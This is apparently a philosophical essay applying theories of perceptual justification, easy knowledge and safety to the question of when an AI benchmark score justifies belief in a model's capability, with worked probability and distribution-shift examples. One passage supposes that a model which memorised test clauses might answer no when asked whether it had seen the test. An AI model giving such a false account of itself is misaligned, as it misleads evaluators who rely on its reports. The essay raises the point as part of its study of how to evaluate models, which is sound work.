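An evaluator always takes far more for granted than they check. They may know when the lawyers wrote the clauses but not have confirmed that the scoring program worked or that nobody altered the results file. Philosophers of perception disagree about whether this kind of trust needs independent support. *Liberals* hold that people may believe what they seem to see unless they have a reason for doubt. *Conservatives* hold that an experience supports a belief only if the person has some independent warrant for assuming that conditions are good. The philosophers discussed here wrote about hands, tables and fuel gauges, not AI tests, so applying their arguments to the contract model goes beyond what they claimed.

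### Two views of trust

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, defends a liberal view. Someone who seems to see a hand in front of them thereby has justification for believing that a hand is there. They don't first need a reason to think that their eyes are working or that they aren't dreaming. Pryor calls this justification *immediate*, because it doesn't rest on justification for any other belief, and *prima facie*, because further evidence can defeat it. If nothing defeats it, it is enough. His main argument is that this is the natural view of perception, and that we should keep it until an objection forces us to give it up. He also distinguishes being justified from being able to show it, since a small child can have a justified belief without being able to defend it.

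Crispin Wright defends the conservative view in *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). He starts from a sceptical argument. If a tape measure gives 1.75 metres for a desk, the measurement seems to support that figure only as strongly as we have reason to think that the tape was accurate and the reading careful. But checking the tape requires another procedure with its own assumptions, and so on without end. Wright replies that we have *entitlements*, which are warrants to trust certain assumptions without evidence. We have one kind of entitlement when we have no sufficient reason to think the assumption false, and any attempt to justify it must rest on further assumptions that are no more secure, and so on without limit.

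Under the second condition, people aren't entitled to assume whatever they like. Wright imagines someone who predicts horse races by rolling dice. This person isn't entitled to assume that the method works, because they could easily test it against race results.

Under this condition, Wright's entitlement doesn't cover the assumption that a public test never reached the contract model's training data. The evaluator may be entitled to trust their memory while reading the results, since any check would rely on memory again. But they can check whether the model had seen the clauses by looking up when the lawyers wrote them, or by asking for new ones. Those checks rely on assumptions about dates and colleagues, which are more secure than the assumption about the training data.

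Wright (2024), in *Perceptual Justification*, distinguishes *lemmas*, which need evidence before anyone relies on them, from *props*, which people may take for granted. Experimenters need some reason to believe that their apparatus is up to standard, and the manufacturer's reputation may provide it. They don't need to investigate whether someone put a hallucinogen in their coffee. Which assumptions count as lemmas can depend on how much the right answer matters. An evaluator whose clients could lose their homes needs evidence that the scoring is sound, but can still take for granted that nobody drugged the coffee.

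### A score is not an experience of a capability

Pryor claims immediate justification only for what an experience represents directly, so his liberalism does not clearly support an evaluator who simply trusts the 96%. A driver who sees the fuel gauge at "E" may believe at once that the tank is empty, but the justification for this belief also rests on background knowledge about cars and gauges. Pryor says the same about judging that someone has passed an exam from the look on their face as they leave.

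The evaluator can be immediately justified in believing that certain marks are on the screen. The further conclusion that the model can find unfair clauses needs background support on both Pryor's view and Wright's. The two views therefore disagree less about benchmarks than about perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that one has hands. The evaluator doesn't have to inspect everything to have this support. Drivers rely on fuel gauges without taking them apart because they know that fuel gauges mostly work. The question is whether evaluators know anything comparable about benchmarks.

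Default trust is also harder to maintain because evaluators have to answer questions about their results. Wright imagines someone who reads the time from a clock tower and is asked whether they are assuming that their eyes work. They reply that they needn't have a view, since they have no reason to doubt it. This sounds irrational, although nobody would have expected them to test their eyes first. The sensible answer is "Well, yes, of course." An evaluator who told a client that they had no view about whether the model had seen the answers would sound just as odd, and the client could not reply that of course everyone assumes it hadn't.

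### Support that does not reach the conclusion

Suppose the evaluator now argues that the model scored high, so the score came from the capability, so it did not come from recalled answers. Each step looks acceptable, yet the evaluator seems to have gained reassurance about contamination without checking for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) discusses several arguments of this form, including one about identical twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. McBride's *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2017) recounts another, from Stewart Cohen. Cohen's son wants a red table, but in the furniture shop he worries that a table that looks red may be a white one under red lights. Cohen offers him the reasoning in the middle column.

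| | The twins | Cohen's table | The contract model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | This girl looks just like Jessica | The table looks red | The model scored 96% |
| Premise | She is Jessica | The table is red | The score came from the capability |
| Conclusion | She isn't Jocelyn | It isn't a white table under red lights | The score didn't come from recalled answers |

Justification *transmits* across an argument when someone's justification for the premise gives them justification for the conclusion. It doesn't transmit in the case of the twins, because the girl's looks support the belief that she is Jessica only if there is already some independent reason to think that she isn't Jocelyn. The argument can't supply that reason, since evidence that supports a claim only on an assumption can't support the assumption itself.

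Transmission can fail even if closure holds. Closure implies that someone who knows the girl is Jessica can also know that she isn't Jocelyn, but it doesn't imply that they can learn this from the argument. The same argument can work with different evidence. If the girl's passport says that she is Jessica, someone with no earlier view about Jocelyn can learn from it that she isn't Jocelyn. A good result on clauses written last week would play the same role for the evaluator.

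The encyclopedia also reports an argument from probability by Roger White, which is easy to illustrate with invented numbers. Before the test, suppose the evaluator gives a probability of 0.5 to the model's being able to judge clauses, 0.2 to its having memorised the answers, and 0.3 to neither. A high score has probability 0.9 in each of the first two cases and 0.05 in the third. After a high score, the probability of memorisation is:

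(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28

The score raises the probability of capability from 50% to about 70%, but it also raises the probability of memorisation from 20% to 28%, so it isn't evidence against memorisation.

### Easy knowledge and bootstrapping

Cohen called the difficulty raised by his table example the problem of *easy knowledge*. If people can know that a table is red just by looking, without first knowing anything about the lighting, it seems they can learn by a trivial deduction that the lighting isn't making a table of another color look red.

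Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* describes Jonathan Vogel's version of the problem, in which Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked whether it is. Each day she notes the reading, such as "full", believes on that basis that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right. After many days she infers from its flawless record that the gauge is reliable. This is called *bootstrapping*. It is a "no-lose" investigation because her procedure could only have counted in the gauge's favour.

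A benchmark can acquire a record in the same way. Suppose the evaluator runs the contract benchmark on ten models and has no other information about them. One scores 96%, so the evaluator concludes that it is good at finding unfair clauses and that the benchmark was right about it. Another scores 55%, so the evaluator concludes that it is bad at the task and that the benchmark was right again. After ten models the evaluator has found no mistakes in the benchmark, because each score was checked only against a conclusion drawn from that score. To learn whether the benchmark is accurate, the evaluator would have to compare its results with something else, such as how often lawyers had to correct each model's work.

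Asking the model whether it has seen the test is not much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of self-defeating checks, which draws on Marc Alspector-Kelly's work, gives the example of asking an informant whether they are sincere, since a liar would also answer yes. A model that had memorised the clauses might still answer no when asked if it had seen the test. Asking it to reproduce the clauses is a better check.

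### What liberals can reply

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pryor replies that this kind of argument can justify its conclusion but can't persuade anyone who doubts it. Someone who suspects that red lights are shining on the table has a reason to distrust how it looks, so they won't accept that it is red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* distinguishes an argument's power to justify from its power to resolve doubt. Pryor's reply won't help an evaluator much, because clients who ask about contamination want their doubt resolved.

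Other liberals concede that the reasoning is bad. Nico Silins holds that experience justifies beliefs immediately, but that the justification for rejecting sceptical possibilities comes from another source. *Liberalism and Conservatism in the Epistemology of Perceptual Belief* raises a puzzle about why this independent justification must always be present if experience can justify beliefs without its help. The paper's own answer is closer to Wright's view.

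Liberals can also blame Roxanne's source. Barnett argues that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about any matter, including its own reliability. On this view, Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she forms a belief about the tank. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) is more permissive, arguing that fairly modest restrictions on her type of reasoning block the objection.

Barnett's diagnosis seems the most useful one for benchmarks. If there is a real question about whether the model saw the test, the evaluator shouldn't yet conclude that the score came from the capability, let alone infer from the score that the model didn't see the test.

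Conservatives have a related problem. According to *On Epistemic Alchemy*, Wright's view seems to let people turn a mere entitlement to accept something into a justification for believing it. *Entitlement, epistemic risk and scepticism* (Moretti 2017) discusses Sebastiano Moruzzi's objection that an entitlement does not reduce the risk of error. If there is a one-in-five chance that the model memorised the test, being entitled to assume that it didn't does not change that chance. Evaluators need evidence about contamination, whichever side is right about perception.

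### Whether the good case provides a better reason

So far both sides have assumed that a successful evaluator and a deceived one have the same reasons. *Disjunctivists*, including John McDowell and Duncan Pritchard, deny the corresponding claim about perception. They reject what Pritchard calls the "highest common factor" argument, which *True, but Inexpressible* sets out as follows. Someone who hallucinates a hand has no better reason to believe it is there than how things appear. Hallucinating a hand may be indistinguishable from seeing one. Therefore, someone who really sees a hand has no better reason either.

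Disjunctivists reply that in the good case the person's reason is that they *see that* there is a hand. Nobody can see that there is a hand unless there is one, so this reason guarantees that the belief is true. The person who hallucinates only seems to have such a reason. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Pritchard's *Epistemological Disjunctivism* notes that Pritchard follows McDowell in holding that the person who has this better reason can also access it. Critics doubt that the person could access it if they can't tell the good case from the bad one. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* suggests that McDowell's argument therefore rests on inconsistent premises.

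Even if disjunctivism is true of seeing a hand, it doesn't obviously carry over to benchmark scores. Someone who sees a hand has the hand itself in view, whereas an evaluator has to infer the capability from the score. An evaluator whose model judged the clauses and one whose model recited the labels both see that the score is 960, and neither is hallucinating. The cases differ in how the model produced its answers, which neither evaluator has seen. A disjunctivist could insist that the first evaluator still has a better reason, namely that the test revealed the capability, but whether it did is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

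### Watching a system work

The disjunctivist's strongest reply is that evaluators don't have to rely on scores. Suppose a lawyer gives the model a lease drafted that morning and watches it work. The model explains that a clause on page four and a definition on page eleven together let the landlord keep any deposit, and it changes its verdict when the lawyer amends the definition. The lawyer can see that the explanation is right. Pryor allows that training may change what people's experiences represent directly, so that someone might come to see a painting as expressionist. Perhaps an experienced lawyer sees faults in a lease similarly. If so, the lawyer's reason for believing that the model found this fault is that they saw it do so, and a deceived observer wouldn't have that reason.

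This is an advantage over reading the score. The lawyer has direct evidence about a piece of work, and the model can't have memorised a lease that didn't exist the day before. But the lawyer saw a success, while the capability concerns thousands of clauses that nobody has shown the model. The lawyer can't recognise that capability by sight, as people can recognise that something is red.

Some experienced testers may feel that they can tell within minutes whether a model is any good. Wright's example of Fred, who sorts day-old chicks by sex, suggests that such impressions need a record of success to support them. Fred looks at a chick, forms an opinion and is nearly always right, but he has no idea how he does it. Wright thinks that only Fred's record justifies his beliefs, even though he forms them by looking. The experts who watched Clever Hans tap out sums wrongly believed that they were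 seeing arithmetic. So although observation strengthens the evaluator's reasons for premise 3, that the performance comes from the capability, the evaluator still has to infer it.

### Defeaters

A *defeater* is evidence that removes or weakens the justification a person would otherwise have. Wright distinguishes *overriding* defeaters, which are evidence that the belief is false, from *undermining* defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the support for the belief and need not make it more likely to be false. If the contract model misses obvious traps in lease after lease, this overrides the evidence from its high score. Finding the labelled clauses in its training data would undermine the score, but the model may still be good at the job.

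Pryor counts only ordinary evidence, the kind that scientists and people in the street use, as a defeater. The bare possibility that a demon is deceiving us is not a defeater, but a ticker tape across one's field of vision with the words "You are a brain in a vat" would be. Someone with such evidence needs an independent way to rule that possibility out before they can rely on their experience again. Similarly, the thought that any model might have seen any test is not a defeater, but a finding that models from this developer can recite this test is.

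Defeaters also differ in which claims they undermine. News that clients will photograph their contracts with old phones undermines premise 4, that deployment won't differ in ways that matter, but not the conclusion that the model judged the test clauses well.

### Whether AI tests have lost default trust

Most documented findings about contaminated tests, shortcuts and faulty scoring are stronger than a bare possibility of error but weaker than evidence about the model in question. Whether they defeat trust in an ordinary benchmark score is debatable, and neither Pryor nor Wright addresses it.

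On one side, the findings are ordinary evidence about widely used tests. Cohen's son had no particular reason to suspect red lights, but if he had read that many furniture shops use them, he would have had a good reason to look at the table in daylight. An evaluator who knows how often researchers have found test items in training data has a similar reason to check further, and cannot tell from the score whether the model was trained on the test items.

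On the other side, people know that perception and memory often go wrong but still trust them. A stick looks bent in water, but that is no reason to doubt the shape of a pencil on a desk. The published failures are also a biased sample, since researchers look for faults and report the ones they find. Audits have documented faults too, so if such faults in tests were enough to defeat every score, every audit would be defeated as well, and the evaluator would have nothing to start from.

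The last of these points is the weakest. It would be a serious objection if every check were as doubtful as the original test, but the date on a newly drafted lease is much less doubtful than the history of a public benchmark. The comparison with perception also fails. People can usually recognise the conditions that produce familiar illusions, such as water or coloured light, and can pick up the stick to check. But an evaluator can't tell from the number 960 that the model memorised the answers.

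The point about biased samples is better. The published cases don't show that most scores are unsound, or that this one is. But an undermining defeater can weaken the support for a belief without making the belief probably false. Someone who learns that one in five of a shop's tables are under red lights should still think that a red-looking table is probably red, but they no longer know it just by looking.

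Default trust is therefore only partly justified for AI tests. An evaluator can still assume that they read the number correctly and that nobody impersonated the model. But if the benchmark was public before the model's training ended, they need evidence that the model hadn't seen the answers, though sometimes a little is enough.

The case for default trust is even weaker for deployment, because the evaluator usually knows in advance of some differences from the test. If the benchmark's clauses came from large websites and the clients will bring leases, the evaluator already has a reason to doubt that the conditions are alike, and would need a reason to think that this difference doesn't matter.

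## Whether the belief could easily have been false

Suppose the evaluator finds good evidence that the contract model hadn't seen the test and concludes that the model can find unfair clauses. Even if this conclusion is true, it might be true by luck, as Alice's belief about the time was. Several philosophers have tried to define this kind of luck by asking what the person would have believed if things had been slightly different.

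### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge requires *sensitivity*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, he held that a person knows a claim by some method only if they would not have believed it by that method had it been false. To apply this condition, philosophers imagine a situation where the claim is false but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one (the closest *possible world* where the claim is false), and ask what the person believes there. If it had not been two o'clock when Alice looked at her stopped clock, she would still have believed that it was, so her belief isn't sensitive.

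Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard prefer a condition called *safety*. It starts from the worlds in which the person holds the belief and asks whether the belief is true there. Each of them formulates it differently:

- Sosa (1999): if the person were to believe the claim, it would be true.
- Williamson (2000): a person who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.
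- Pritchard (2005), in the version that *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) quotes: in nearly all, if not all, nearby worlds where the person forms the belief in the same way, it is true.

Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close world. Pritchard allows a few, though later versions of his condition allow none in the closest worlds.

Safety is not equivalent to sensitivity, though it may look like its contrapositive. In an example from David Lewis, Boris stayed away from a party because Olga was there. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away.

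A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose the evaluator believes that nobody stole the private clauses from the lawyers' computers and gave them to the model's developer. This belief isn't sensitive, because the evaluator would still hold it if a skilled thief had done so, but it is safe if such a theft could not easily have happened. Nozick's condition implies that the evaluator can know where the score came from without knowing that there was no theft, and Nozick, like Dretske, gave up closure as a result. Defenders of safety can keep closure, because if a theft could easily have happened, the evaluator's belief about where the score came from would also have been unsafe.

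A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In an example of Goldman's, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to be right when it reads 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief that it is 38°C is sensitive. But the belief is not safe, because in another close world nobody distracts her and she believes a false reading.

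### Whether the score would have shown a lack of capability

The evaluator's belief that the model has the capability is sensitive if the model would have scored low without it. Without the capability, the model would have scored far lower if it had guessed, but just as high if it had memorised the labels. If the benchmark has been on the web for years, a model that memorised the labels may well be the closest alternative to the actual one, and then the evaluator's belief isn't sensitive.

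Sensitivity concerns only the closest way for a claim to be false. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has a related requirement that covers more of the ways a claim could be false. She holds that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe* test, meaning one the claim would probably have failed if it were false.

Severity is a matter of probability, so the evaluator can sometimes calculate it. Suppose the claim is that the model is right about more than 95% of clauses of this kind. If its true rate were exactly 95%, it would score below 960 out of 1,000 about 92% of the time, and more often if the rate were lower. A score of 960 is therefore a severe test of that claim. It is not a severe test of the claim that the rate is above 96%, because a model with a rate of exactly 96% would score 960 or more slightly over half the time.

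These figures bear only on premise 2, the step from the test items to others of the same kind. Premise 3 says that the performance comes from the capability, and a test of that premise can be severe against one rival explanation but weak against another. With the probabilities used earlier, a test on fresh clauses has a 95% chance of exposing recall but only a 10% chance of exposing a shortcut. Unlike Bayes' theorem, Mayo's requirement needs no prior probabilities, so an evaluator who doesn't know how common shortcuts are can still report that the test was severe against recall and weak against shortcuts.

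### The driver among the façades

An evaluator might run a severe test by accident. *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2014) retells a famous case of this sort from Goldman's 1976 paper on discrimination. A man with good eyesight is driving through the countryside when he gets a clear view of a barn and believes that it is a barn. He doesn't realise that the area is full of fake barns and that he happens to be looking at the only real one. Many philosophers think that he doesn't know he is seeing a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake.

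Alice's clock was broken, but the driver's eyes work properly, and his luck lies in his surroundings. The case can be applied to AI testing in two ways, with either the evaluator or the model in the driver's position.

Suppose nine of the ten public benchmarks of contract clauses have leaked or have faulty scoring. The evaluator picks one without checking it, and it happens to be the sound one. The model scores 96% because it can find unfair clauses, and the evaluator believes that it can.

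It is hard to say whether this belief is safe. The model really is capable, so the evaluator would have been right about it even after choosing a leaked benchmark. The same difficulty arises if the driver thinks "that is a barn", because the building in front of him could not easily have been a façade. Sosa's condition applies only to the claim that the person actually believes, so it can't explain why the driver would fail to know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson and Pritchard also count false beliefs that the person could easily have formed in the same way about other things. On their versions, it matters that the evaluator could easily have tested a useless model on a leaked benchmark and believed that it was capable too.

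The verdict also depends on how we describe the evaluator's method. The method could easily have misled them if it was "trusting a public benchmark", but not if it was "trusting this benchmark". Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the *generality problem*, and Williamson accepts that it arises for safety. The evaluator's reason for choosing the benchmark also matters. If the advice service had always required this one, the evaluator could not easily have used the other nine, just as the driver could not easily have been fooled by façades in a valley they were never going to visit.

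The model would be in the driver's position if it judged one letting agent's leases well and most other leases badly, and by chance every client so far had brought a lease from that agent. Its record would be perfect. If the evaluator concluded that the model can find unfair clauses in clients' leases generally, that conclusion would be false, and no condition on knowledge would be needed to explain what went wrong. The narrower conclusion, that the model can handle this agent's leases, may be true and well supported.

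The remedies also differ. An evaluator who may have chosen a sound benchmark by luck should examine the benchmark, while one whose model may have been given only easy leases should test it on others.

### Whether the driver knows

Colaço and colleagues tested whether people outside philosophy share the judgement that the driver doesn't know. They questioned 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York, using a story with houses instead of barns. In the story, Gerald drives his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings and the townspeople have put up façades. He correctly identifies a cow and a real house. Participants rated whether he knew he had seen the cow, or the house, on a scale from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows").

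The 169 people who passed the comprehension questions were somewhat less willing to credit Gerald with knowledge of the house than of the cow, but on average they still did so. The average ratings were 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house when he had not yet passed any façades, and 5.19 and 4.51 when he had already passed many. The average for the house was 3.64 among participants over 30 and 4.89 among younger participants.

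In *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021) repeated the experiment online and found no effect of age. Of the 348 people who passed their comprehension questions, 65.8% said that Gerald knew he had seen a house. Showing some participants a picture of the scene helped more of them understand the story but didn't change how they judged it. Philosophers disagree about the case too. William Lycan, for example, has defended a view on which the driver does know.

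The lay answers are weak evidence about knowledge in the strict sense, because some people may use "knows" to mean little more than feeling sure. Bergenholtz and colleagues asked some participants whether Gerald knew that he had seen more than one real house, though the story mentions only one. Among those who had credited him with knowing about the house and who thought it *seemed* to him that he had seen several, about half said he knew that he had.

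If the driver does know, either safety isn't necessary for knowledge or the façades don't count as close enough to matter. An evaluator who happened on the sound benchmark could then know what the model can do, however many flawed benchmarks there were. This wouldn't much help the advice service, which might hear equally confident reports from evaluators who had used the other nine and would still need someone to check which benchmark was sound.

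The dispute over whether the driver knows he is looking at a barn matters even less when the model is in his position. People who think he knows this needn't think he can tell barns from façades, and in this area he can't. The service wants to know whether the model can tell unfair clauses from fair ones, and a run of leases on which it couldn't make a mistake doesn't show that.

### Knowing that an output is right

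Vandenburgh applies safety to a different belief, the one a user forms on reading a model's output. Trusting a model here means accepting its output without investigating further. Vandenburgh argues that such trust is appropriate only if the user is in a position to know that the output is right. A model can be highly reliable without putting its users in that position, because knowledge requires that the output be right for the right reasons and that it would also have been right in nearby cases.

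For example, a model might identify gulls by the water behind them. It could classify nearly every bird it is shown correctly and still label a warbler in front of the same water as a gull. Its correct classifications of gulls are therefore unsafe. So were the correct diagnoses from the Covid X-ray models that relied on the position of patients' shoulders.

The place where a model is used can also make its output unsafe. Vandenburgh imagines a model that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its diagnoses may be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis of Covid is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and the model would still have said Covid. Like the driver among the façades, a doctor who relies on the correct diagnosis has a true belief that could easily have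 been false.

The demand for right reasons turns out to be weaker than it sounds. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant number affects the calculation but never the answer, so every output is safe. Finding that a model uses an irrelevant feature is a reason to look for nearby errors, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

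Vandenburgh's conclusion doesn't settle whether the evaluator knows that the model has the capability. The evaluator may know that the contract model is right about roughly 96% of clauses, while a tenant who reads that clause seven is fair may still not know that it is, since the model might have labelled a very similar but unfair clause as fair. A lawyer who checks clause seven can know that the model was right about it without knowing how good the model is. Errors on similar clauses can make the tenant's belief about clause seven unsafe even if it is true, but they count against the truth of the evaluator's belief, because that belief is about those clauses too.

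### The reliabilist reply

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a less demanding standard, computational reliabilism, under which a model only has to be usually right in the setting where people use it. Vandenburgh reports that they don't think a good test score is enough to establish this. It may also take a history of successful use, evidence that the model is robust, or the support of experts in the field.

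Reliabilism can handle some of Vandenburgh's cases. The model makes many mistakes in the hospital with many SARS patients, so a reliabilist can also advise the doctors not to trust it. The two sides disagree about nearby cases that hardly ever happen. If warblers almost never appear near water, the gull model remains reliable, so a reliabilist has no objection to it.

The reliabilist standard suits the capability claim, which is about results on clients' clauses. Vandenburgh's standard matters more to a tenant who is about to sign, because a low average error rate is little help if the system gets their own clause wrong.

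But reliability always means reliability over some set of cases, and someone has to choose the set. Kearney and Pilarski (2019) raise this problem in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* for programs that learn to predict their sensor readings. Checking such a program in every possible state isn't feasible, and they argue that nothing in the world singles out a smaller set of states as the right one.

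They also show that accuracy can favour the wrong program. Two programs had to predict the angle of a robotic arm's elbow over about the next two and a half seconds. One just followed the current angle, while the other anticipated movements, so that its predictions rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The first program had the smaller error. Anyone judging by error alone would therefore have been wrong about which program could predict the arm's movements.

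### A measurement of nearby cases

Evaluators can find out how a model does on nearby cases by testing it on them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants, which the researchers made by changing names, reordering clauses or altering an image while keeping the task and its difficulty the same. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

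Their strictest measure is the chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four runs each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answered a question correctly on c of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A single failure reduces this from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of these figures for its four questions. The table gives the averages for the five best models.

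| Model | One question, one run | One question, four runs | Four variants, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Repeating the same question lowered each model's score by less than two points, while adding the variants lowered it by five to 13.

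Failure on one question in a family hardly predicted failure on the others. If the models had lacked an ability that the family required, they would have tended to fail all its questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of getting a question right four times running. If its failures on the four questions in a family had been independent, it would have scored 77.4% on whole families, close to the 80.5% it achieved. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family, it usually failed just one of the four. Kelly and colleagues conclude that these models rarely lack the underlying capability but don't use it consistently.

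In roughly one family in seven, on average, even these models would make at least one mistake in 16 tries at questions that look equally easy. Someone relying on a single answer therefore has reason for caution, because a correct answer to one of these questions may be less safe than a score of 97% suggests.

A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time, so the 86% isn't a sign of special fragility. People make slips too, and individual human testers were right only 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final benchmark. The researchers didn't give them the variants, but if their slips were independent, they would get four such questions right in a row only 68% of the time. Most of us would still say that a person can count coffee mugs and often knows how many there are. If knowledge required perfect performance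 on every close variant, people would lose much of theirs as well.

The researchers also kept an original question or a variant only if at least one of the models they used during development had failed it. The questions are therefore not a random sample of easy ones, and we can't infer from the results how often the same models would fail on close variants of everyday requests.

### What counts as a nearby case

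A variant test shows how a model does on the variants that someone chose to write, but not whether those are the nearby cases. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all runs, the models failed that variant 78 times out of 108, and failed the other three questions only 11 times in total. Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four required the same reasoning. Perhaps the models failed on a case very close to ones they had mastered, or perhaps that variant was harder in a way the checkers missed. Human results on the variant might have helped decide between these explanations, but the human testers saw only the original questions.

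Measuring how much two images differ pixel by pixel cannot replace such judgements, as Vandenburgh explains. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the situation would have been almost the same, but nearly every pixel of the X-ray could have been different. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images would be identical, but the situations would be very different. Counting changed words has the same problem for text. Adding "not" to a clause changes one word and may reverse its effect, while a complete redraft may leave its legal meaning unchanged.

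Even with an agreed measure, someone would have to decide how near is near enough. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, built classifiers that attach "I know", "I may know" or "I don't know" to each answer. In one version, the label depends on the training examples within a fixed distance of the new case. The classifier outputs "I know" if they all belong to the class it has predicted, "I may know" if only some do, and "I don't know" if none do. If the distance is tiny, it finds no examples and never outputs "I know", and if the distance is enormous, it finds examples of every class and can only output "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the distance that produced the most "I know" labels, which is a sensible engineering decision but doesn't establish how near is near enough for knowledge.

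Williamson doesn't expect a measure of similarity between cases. He thinks that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows, so safety can't serve as an independent test of knowledge. He may be right about the concept, but an evaluator who wants to apply safety then has no quantity to calculate.

Vandenburgh suggests a more usable criterion, on which a possibility is near if it is likely enough given the output and the setting. This explains why SARS patients matter in one hospital and not in another. It also lets the advice service judge which possibilities are near by counting the kinds of lease people bring in. If one lease in ten contains a clause that refers to a definition elsewhere, the evaluator should test the model on such clauses, but can leave out leases written in verse if nobody has ever brought one in.

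We still need to say how likely is likely enough, and Williamson objects to any answer in terms of small risks. If someone is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, it should follow that they are safe from being shot. But it doesn't follow if "safe" only means that the risk is small, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Similarly, if the contract model is right about 96% of clauses and its errors are independent, it will get every clause right in only about 20% of leases with 40 clauses. A tenant who treats each verdict as safe enough will usually be wrong to conclude that the model is right about the whole lease.

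The evaluator's belief about the capability is less vulnerable to this if it allows for some errors. The claim that the model catches at least nine in ten unfair clauses doesn't become false because the model misses one, or would have missed a reworded version of one. The belief would be unsafe if the evaluator could easily have accepted the same claim about a model that catches only seven in ten. The evaluator can guard against this by having lawyers redraft a few hundred unfair clauses in the ways landlords commonly vary them, and checking how many of the new versions the model catches.

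## When deployment inputs, users and tools differ from the test

A model that catches unfair clauses however landlords redraft them may still do badly for the advice service. Clients may bring a different mix of contracts from the benchmark's, the law may have changed since the lawyers wrote their labels, or clients may leave out the page that the model needs. Premise 4 is the claim that deployment does not differ from the test in ways that matter, and any of these differences could make it false. Deployment is certain to differ from the test in some way, so the evaluator has to work out which differences matter and by how much.

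### Three kinds of shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference in statistical make-up between the test data and the data a system receives in use. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | The right label for a given input | Clients bring more leases and fewer website terms |
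| Label shift | How common each label is | What the inputs with a given label look like | Clients bring contracts they already suspect, so more clauses are unfair |
| Concept shift | The right label for a given input | Often, the inputs themselves | Parliament bans a fee that was lawful when the lawyers labelled the clauses |

Label shift can change accuracy even if the model handles each class exactly as it did before. Suppose that 100 of the benchmark's 1,000 clauses are unfair. The model catches 78 of them and correctly clears 882 of the 900 fair ones, which makes 960 right answers. If 30% of the clients' clauses are unfair, its accuracy for them is

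0.3 × 0.78 + 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.92

However, its flags would be correct more often on the clients' clauses. On the benchmark, 78 of the 96 clauses it flagged (81%) were unfair. Among the clients' clauses, about 94% of those it flagged would be, because more of the clauses are unfair, leaving fewer fair ones to flag by mistake.

Concept shift is harder to notice because the contracts may look the same as before. The model keeps marking the banned fee as acceptable, which is still correct according to the benchmark's labels, so someone has to know that the law has changed to notice the error.

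### Reweighting the test results

If the evaluator knows how the mix of inputs has changed, they can sometimes correct the score without running the model again. Suppose that 900 of the test clauses were of common kinds and 100 of rare kinds, and that the model was right on 99% of the common ones and 69% of the rare ones. That makes 891 + 69 = 960. Among the clients' clauses, 40% are of the rare kinds. If the model does as well on each kind as it did in the test, its accuracy will be

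0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.87

The error rate has more than tripled, from 4% to 13%, although the model is the same.

Statisticians call this *reweighting*. In general, the expected error in use is

R_use(f) = E_test[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = P_use(x) / P_test(x)

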